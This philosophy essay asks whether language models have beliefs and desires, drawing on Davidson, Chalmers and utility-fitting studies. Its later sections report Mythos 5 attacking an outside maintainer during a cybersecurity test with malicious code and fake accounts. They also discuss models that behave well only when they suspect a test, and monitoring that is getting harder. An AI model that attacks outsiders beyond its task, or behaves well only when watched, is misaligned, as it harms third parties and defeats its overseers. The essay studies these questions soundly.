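The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that believing something requires being able to give it up in the face of strong evidence. A trained model might seem unable to do this, because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The reply is that models also learn within a conversation. If a user shows a chatbot a notice that Flight 19 now leaves at 9:10, the chatbot can use the new time for the rest of the exchange. It may have lost this information by the next conversation, but people also forget things they have learned.

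Philosophers also disagree about what a model inherits from its training text. According to Saul Kripke, someone who knows nothing true about Einstein can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to Einstein. Steffen Koch argues that language models join such chains through the texts they learn from. Wheeler objects in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that training uses those texts as data about sequences of words, not as remarks about anybody, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy.

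Wheeler thinks the names refer anyway, because the designers meant to build something that gives true answers and succeeded. His thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it reads 70.3°F because somebody designed it to display the temperature. On this view, an accidental duplicate of a language model would state no truths, because nobody designed it to.

This may explain how a chatbot's answer can be true, but it gives no reason to call the chatbot a believer. The thermostat does not believe that the room is warm, and Davidson already allowed that a machine's answers might get their meaning from its programmer. Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that the makers' purposes can matter so much. If two teams built identical models, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the second to produce meaningful text.

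### Interaction with an interpreter

A user and a chatbot can respond to the same photograph. If the chatbot calls a ketch a yawl, the user can ask where the small mast stands, and the chatbot can look again and correct itself. This exchange has much of the structure Davidson called triangulation. But he also required each party to know that the other has the same object in mind, and the mismatched answers about Robin give reason to doubt that the models in that test keep track of other minds that well.

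It is also unclear which thing the user is interpreting, because one set of weights can serve many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. This agrees with the suggestion that each conversation involves a separate agent. If so, most of the learning took place before the agent existed, so it starts with many responses that it did not acquire for itself, rather like Swampman. But unlike Swampman's responses, which came from a bolt of lightning, these came from training on what people wrote about the world.

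Agents that work with a person on things both can inspect come closest to meeting all four conditions, but only for a limited range of beliefs. Chatbots that receive only text mostly fail the causal contact condition, however much they appear to know.

### The argument from new names

Many interpretationists require less than Davidson did. In the version Lederman and Mahowald discuss, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple stored rules, fails this test even if it fools people, because we can use the rules to predict even its mistakes. For a modern language model, a full account of the weights would be accurate but far too complicated to use, while attributing beliefs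 to the model is easy and often yields correct predictions. For example, if a model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

Davidson would answer that a chatbot is like his heat-seeking missile, whose supposed beliefs he attributed to its designers. But the chatbot's developers have never heard of Lu, so we cannot trace a belief about Lu's office to them.

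Lederman and Mahowald add an argument from new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", someone who criticised the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and died in the reaction that followed. The argument is then:

1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in this text.
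2. The name did not get this reference from the training text, where nobody used it for Robespierre.
3. A new name gets its reference from somebody's intention to use it for a particular thing.
4. The intentions of the developers, the user and the readers do not explain the reference.
5. So the model intended to refer to Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald offer this argument only as some evidence that models have attitudes. The fourth premise is open to question, because a user who asks for an invented name presumably intends it to stand for whomever the text describes. They reply that the name would still refer if a random process had generated the same request. But if nobody had made the request, it would be much less obvious that "Marion Starlight" referred to anyone, so this reply weakens the first premise.

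### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue by contrast that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models lack the necessary intentions. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention settles which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that every expression needs such an intention to have a meaning, since any sounds or marks could mean countless things. The intention need not be conscious, as it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to speak.

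One of their reasons for the last step is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment. This is true only when the word enters the network. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then changes the numbers to take account of earlier words, so "bat" after "cave" can end up with a different encoding from "bat" after "cricket".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, whose speakers have written texts with exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours, so meaning seems to make no difference to it. This shows that the weights alone do not settle what a model's words are about. But brains alone do not settle what a person's words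 are about either, as the case of Fred and Ted and their two towns called Castlemaine shows. What a model's words are about may also depend on what caused the texts it learned from. If the two models had also learned from labelled photographs, they would have differed, because the two communities would use the same word to label different things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of a sentence. On their account, both seem to make sense because we pretend that somebody wrote them, and with a chatbot we can learn a lot by pretending. The comparison works less well for agents. If an agent outputs "I will delete the duplicate file" and then deletes it, the connection between the words and the file exists outside the reader's imagination.

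### Quasi-beliefs

We may want to discuss what a model will do without settling whether it really has beliefs. For example, a programmer might need to know whether an agent is treating a computer as a Linux machine. Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief" for such cases. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it as believing something on the basis of its behaviour, whether or not it really does. Quasi-desires work the same way. An agent that quasi-believes it is on a Linux machine and quasi-desires to list the files will usually choose the Linux command.

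By a low enough standard, a robot vacuum cleaner quasi-believes that there is a wall ahead. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, although ELIZA and a language model do not seem to differ only in degree. He thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

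How easily a system qualifies as having quasi-beliefs depends on how good the interpretation has to be. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, ELIZA has none, because its rules explain its behaviour better than quasi-beliefs would. Even a low standard would do no harm as long as we don't conclude from a model's quasi-beliefs either that it has real beliefs or that it doesn't.

An interpretationist who thinks only behaviour matters will say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Davidson could not say this, because he also required the right history. On his view, Swampman has no beliefs, despite having a lifetime's worth of quasi-beliefs.

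### Consciousness and moral status

An interpretationist can conclude that a language model has beliefs without concluding that it is conscious. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that on this view people have beliefs because beliefs explain enough of what they do, not because they are conscious. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that language models are conscious or sentient. A philosopher who thinks that belief requires consciousness will disagree with the interpretationist, and would need evidence that the model is conscious before crediting it with beliefs.

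Having beliefs also doesn't settle whether a being can be harmed. Desires are more relevant, since on one account of well-being, things go badly for someone when their desires are frustrated. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this as a reason to care whether models have desires, and add that moral status may also require consciousness. If desires are enough, an agent that really wants its tests to pass is slightly worse off when they fail, but if consciousness is also required, the failure harms the agent only if it is conscious. Describing the agent as having quasi-desires leaves the question open, because the term was meant to avoid saying whether the desires are real.

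A being without beliefs may still matter morally. Even if Davidson was right that dogs have no beliefs, a dog can be in pain. So failing all four of his conditions would not show that a language model has no feelings.

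## Working out what a language model believes and wants

Anyone who decides that a language model can be interpreted still has to choose an interpretation. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a coding agent follows its instructions because it wants to or because it thinks someone is watching. The answer matters even to people who credit models only with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, because those also have to fit what the model does.

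### The network, the conversation and the character

Kurt's interpreter knows which remarks are his because they all come from one person. With a language model, it is less clear whose attitudes she is looking for. Millière and Buckner explain that the first stage of training produces a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way but cannot reliably hold a conversation. A base model can continue either a sermon or an atheist's pamphlet, so it would be odd to credit it with the views in either. Further training makes the model answer as a helpful assistant, but users can still ask it to play someone else.

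Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had one network choose between pairs of outcomes while playing various American politicians, using instructions such as "You are Joe Biden". *Utility Engineering* then estimates how much each character valued each outcome. The values for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Sanders and Donald Trump it was 0.13. The network's weights were the same throughout, so an interpreter who pooled all these answers would have to attribute conflicting wishes to it. It makes more sense to attribute the wishes to the characters, just as we attribute the wish to kill the king to Macbeth rather than to the actor playing him.

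Even a small change of role can alter the preferences a model expresses. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which models rated job applicants' cover letters while playing the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The researchers chose roles that should not lead to different views of a letter's quality, but the models' preferences on some cultural traits shifted with the role.

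Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation are mainly about the network, while questions about action are mainly about the chatbot built on it. This division is useful, but what the network represents can differ from what the character it plays believes. For example, a network playing a medieval monk may generate the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth, although its weights carry the information that the Earth goes round the Sun.

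Davidson's requirement of coherence applies to the beliefs of one thinker, so the interpreter needs to know which answers to attribute to the same one. She can reasonably start by treating the assistant in a single conversation as one thinker. But she should not invent a new character each time a model contradicts itself, because she would then never find a model incoherent. To separate two sets of answers, she needs a reason other than the contradiction itself, such as a different instruction at the start.

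### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know whether models' preferences are coherent enough to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes.

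The answers varied, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows for noise. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that fluctuates around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a parrot has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the observed choices. If they also predict choices that it did not use in the calculation, the preferences are coherent in this sense.

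Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

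Some models kept answering "A" whichever outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference, which the format gave the models no direct way to express, and counted such answers as an even split. The utilities they estimated then predicted the models' other choices better. This interpretation is charitable in Davidson's sense because it explains an apparently senseless habit by an attitude that fits the rest of the model's behaviour.

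### How this differs from preferring true

Davidson's interpreter also starts with preferences between sentences, but she does not know what the sentences mean. Mazeika and colleagues assume that "You receive a kayak" means to the model what it means to them.

It is sensible to assume that the models use most of the words in the usual way, because they learned English from people who do. The researchers also asked the questions in seven languages and found that two models' rankings stayed much the same. This suggests that the rankings depend on what the sentences have in common across languages rather than on particular English words. The word "you" is harder to interpret, because it might refer to the network, the assistant in that conversation, or an imagined person who could own a kayak. A preference for "You receive $500,000" means something different in each case, and the choices alone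 do not show which reading is right.

Davidson also wanted to derive credences from preferences, and one of the results shows how an experimenter might do it. In larger models, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities for individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was to win, as Jeffrey's averaging axiom requires. Suppose that only two Democrats could win, and that a model assigns a utility of 2 to the first one's victory, 0 to the second's, and 1.5 to "A Democrat wins". If w is the probability that the first candidate wins, given that a Democrat does, then 2w + 0 × (1 − w) = 1.5, so w is 3/4. The model's credence that the first candidate will win is therefore three times its credence that the second will.

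Preferences of this kind alone would still fit different combinations of credences and desirabilities, as with the calm and the anxious Kurt. But Mazeika and colleagues also offered gambles with stated chances, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. These work like Ramsey's bets and could rule out the alternative combinations, provided that the model believes the stated chances.

### Changing the question

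The most striking results concerned the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got such figures by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b.

The constant b differs between countries. If a is the same for both, one Japanese life is worth as much as N American lives when a × ln N equals the difference between the two constants. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.2, Japan's constant is 0.46 higher, and the two variances add up to 1. Then N is 10, but the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68 per cent of the time. A fairly weak tendency can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate if the model's choices depend little on how many people it saves.

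*Randomness, Not Representation* tested whether the answer format also affected the model's answers. When GPT-4o had to express a preference on a four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. They conclude that the apparent values result largely from how researchers ask.

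This result makes it much less plausible that GPT-4o wants Americans to die rather than Japanese people. But it does not prove that the model values everyone equally, because its training may have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model might deny such preferences if asked directly. We need to know what it would do when lives seemed to depend on its choice and nobody had asked about nationality.

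Other changes of wording have mattered just as much. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3 per cent of responses to one prompt and 68.8 per cent of responses to a logically equivalent one. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that their preference rankings stayed stable when they added typing errors, relabelled the options or rephrased the question. These changes either left the descriptions of the outcomes alone or translated them, so the two results need not conflict. A model may have stable preferences between outcomes and still be easily swayed by the wording of a dilemma.

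In Jeffrey's theory, logically equivalent sentences must be equally desirable, so a model that prefers one of two equivalent sentences to the other has no consistent set of desirabilities. Davidson's interpreter could ask whether the sentences are equivalent in the model's own language. If the model drew different conclusions from them, she might have mistranslated one. If it drew the same conclusions and still preferred one, she should count the preference as irrational.

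It is also unclear whether these preferences affect anything besides a model's answers to questions about preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated preferences with their choices in more detailed scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that those scenarios were still hypothetical, and that a model would be unlikely to think it faced a real choice.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models something they seemed to want. The researchers first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each task was a competition, and the prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked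 high in some cases and low in others. Other models then judged the entries without seeing what the prompt had promised.

The models did not work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly, although they should have if the fitted utilities were like desires. Entries written for those outcomes won 51 per cent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 77 per cent of the time, so the models were able to do better work.

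When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models wrote worse entries than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor, and these entries won only about 40 per cent of the time. The promise therefore had some influence, so an interpreter cannot easily defend the desires by saying that the models did not believe in the sponsor. But training against helping with harmful requests might explain the worse entries without any belief about a sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. For Davidson, a state that never moved an agent towards its object would hardly be a desire, so these utilities look more like the model's judgements about which outcomes are better.

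### Good conduct in a test

Whenever a model behaves well under observation, interpreters can explain its behaviour by different combinations of belief and desire. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, faced this problem after a serious incident in July 2026. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the exercise during a cybersecurity test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

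*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this was by putting eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. They could also read the reasoning each model wrote as it worked.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not complete the attack |
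|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but we should not attribute the same aims to them. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well attack if the attack were easier.

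The record of Opus 5.5 also has two explanations, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct. Opus 5.5 may object to attacking outsiders, or it may care only about finishing the task and avoiding disapproval. Suppose that finishing the task by attacking is worth 10 to it, and give the two versions these invented values:

| Version | Attacking an outsider | Being caught in a test | Total if a test is 90% likely | Total if a test is 10% likely |
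|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous | −30 | 0 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Calculating | 0 | −40 | 10 − 36 = −26 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

Both versions refrain from attacking when they are fairly sure they are being tested. To tell them apart, we would have to see what the model does when it has the same opportunity but thinks nobody is testing it. The scrupulous version will still refrain, and the calculating one will attack.

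This observation is hard to make, because a convincing test has to look like ordinary work to a model that is good at spotting tests. Choosing only the runs in which a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test may not solve the problem. Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers said that it was at least partly such a test. The question may have prompted the thought, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not claim that the newer models have better aims.

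Bad conduct is also harder to interpret when a model believes that nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. If it believed this, its attacks show that it is willing to go beyond its instructions, but not that it is willing to hurt people.

### Attacking someone it calls real

During the original incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have been unwilling to harm anyone but mistaken about the maintainer, or it may have realised that he could be real and not cared enough. If finishing the task is again worth 10, the two interpretations might look like this:

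| Version | Credence that he is real | Value of harming a real person | Total at first | Total once convinced that he is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 0.1 | −40 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| Unconcerned | 0.9 | −5 | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Both versions attack at first. If we convince the model that the maintainer is real, the mistaken version should stop and the unconcerned version should carry on.

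Järviniemi and colleagues tried this in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation. With about four pieces added, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not permitted. But even when all 16 were added, it went on attacking in every run.

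This seems to favour the unconcerned version, but the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary. Mythos 5 may have accepted that the maintainer was real when someone asked, yet gone on treating him as simulated while it worked. The researchers found evidence that it was biased towards concluding that he was simulated. For example, it often inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly bad arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", and it resembles how Carlos persuades himself that he will pass his driving test.

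We could separate the two interpretations by looking for choices whose success depends on whether the maintainer is real. A real person sleeps, goes on holiday and takes time to answer, while a simulated one might reply at any hour. If Mythos 5 planned its messages around his sleeping hours, it would be treating him as real even while attacking him, and we could no longer excuse the attack as the result of a false belief. If it expected instant replies at four in the morning, it would be more plausible that it mistakenly believed he was simulated. Like Ramsey's method, this measures a belief by its effect on choices that the disputed desire doesn't affect.

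Mythos 5 may also simply have known the maintainer was real and not thought about it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack worked better than giving it the facts. When the researchers added a section with that instruction to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, far fewer than before. This suggests that it gives more weight to what someone has told it not to do than to what will happen to the maintainer.

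### Evidence from inside the network

Lewis allowed his interpreter to use all the physical facts about Karl, which nobody could collect in practice. Researchers can come much closer with a language model, because they can record its weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works). Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for working out a system's attitudes from such facts. The ideal result would be a "thought log", a running list of the system's important beliefs and goals. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

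To work out what a language model believes and wants, we need to know more than which concepts are active. A network processing *kill* and *humans* could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition doesn't establish whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it.

A common method is to train a probe, a small program that reads a fact from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

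score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

Researchers show the network many statements they know to be true or false, and adjust w and b until the score is positive for the true ones and negative for the false ones. They have used such methods to read the board position from Othello-GPT.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the information and checking whether the network's output changes. In Othello-GPT, they changed the activations so that the probes found a white piece where there had been a black one, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model loses much of its ability to match verbs with their subjects after researchers erase the information about singular and plural.

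Interventions can also show that a representation is too isolated to be much of a belief. By altering one layer of a language model, researchers made it answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and even advise people to fly to Rome to see it. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would connect the tower to Rome and Rome to the tower.

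The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. They can be applied to a pattern of activity that seems to represent the maintainer as real:

- Accuracy: the pattern usually appears when people are real and not when they are simulated, at least where the model has good evidence.
- Coherence: when the network represents him as real, it does not also represent him as simulated.
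- Uniformity: the network represents truth in the same way for other subjects, such as files or the weather.
- Use: changing the pattern changes what the model does.

The accuracy and coherence criteria correspond closely to Davidson's two principles of charity, and the use criterion reflects his view that beliefs cause actions. Othello-GPT does well on accuracy and use, but it covers only one subject, so we can hardly test it for uniformity. The altered belief about the Eiffel Tower does well on use but poorly on coherence.

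### Ties that a probe could break

Suppose researchers found a pattern that met all four criteria and represented the maintainer as real. The model would be acting on a false belief if the pattern disappeared whenever Mythos 5 went back to work, but would know what it was doing if the pattern stayed. The researchers could then strengthen the pattern during the attack. If the attack continued anyway, it would be hard to blame ignorance.

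A similar experiment could help with Opus 5.5. Researchers could weaken a pattern inside the model that represents someone as testing it. If the model then began to attack, its good conduct probably depended on suspecting a test. If it still refrained, the scrupulous interpretation would be more likely. The researchers would not need to build a perfectly convincing test, but they would have to check that they had not damaged something else, such as the model's ability to plan an attack.

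Other ties between interpretations would remain. A probe alone, like a scan of Kurt's brain, would not be enough to distinguish a goal from its opposite, or to determine what someone like Vera means by "blue".

Chalmers notes that present probes work best for belief-like states and do not obviously extend to goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's fitted utilities from its activations, and in larger models the predictions came close to the utilities fitted to the model's choices. But they trained the probes on the same forced choices, so the probes would reproduce a preference for one country's citizens even if it existed only because the model had no neutral option.

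Probes for belief depend on interpretation in a similar way. To train one, researchers must label examples as true or false, so they must know what the sentences mean and which are true. They also assume that the network mostly gets such examples right, which is the principle of charity again. If they reversed the sign of every number in the probe, it would detect falsehood as accurately as it had detected truth. The researchers decide which direction counts as belief and which as disbelief by matching the activations to sentences they already understand, because nothing in the activations themselves settles this.

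The choice of examples also matters, because if every true sentence in the training set is widely accepted, a probe may learn to detect what people commonly say. Researchers could test for this by trying the probe on true statements that few people believe. If the network is playing the medieval monk, they will still have to decide whether a pattern that marks "The Earth goes round the Sun" as true shows what the monk believes or only what the network needs to know to play him.
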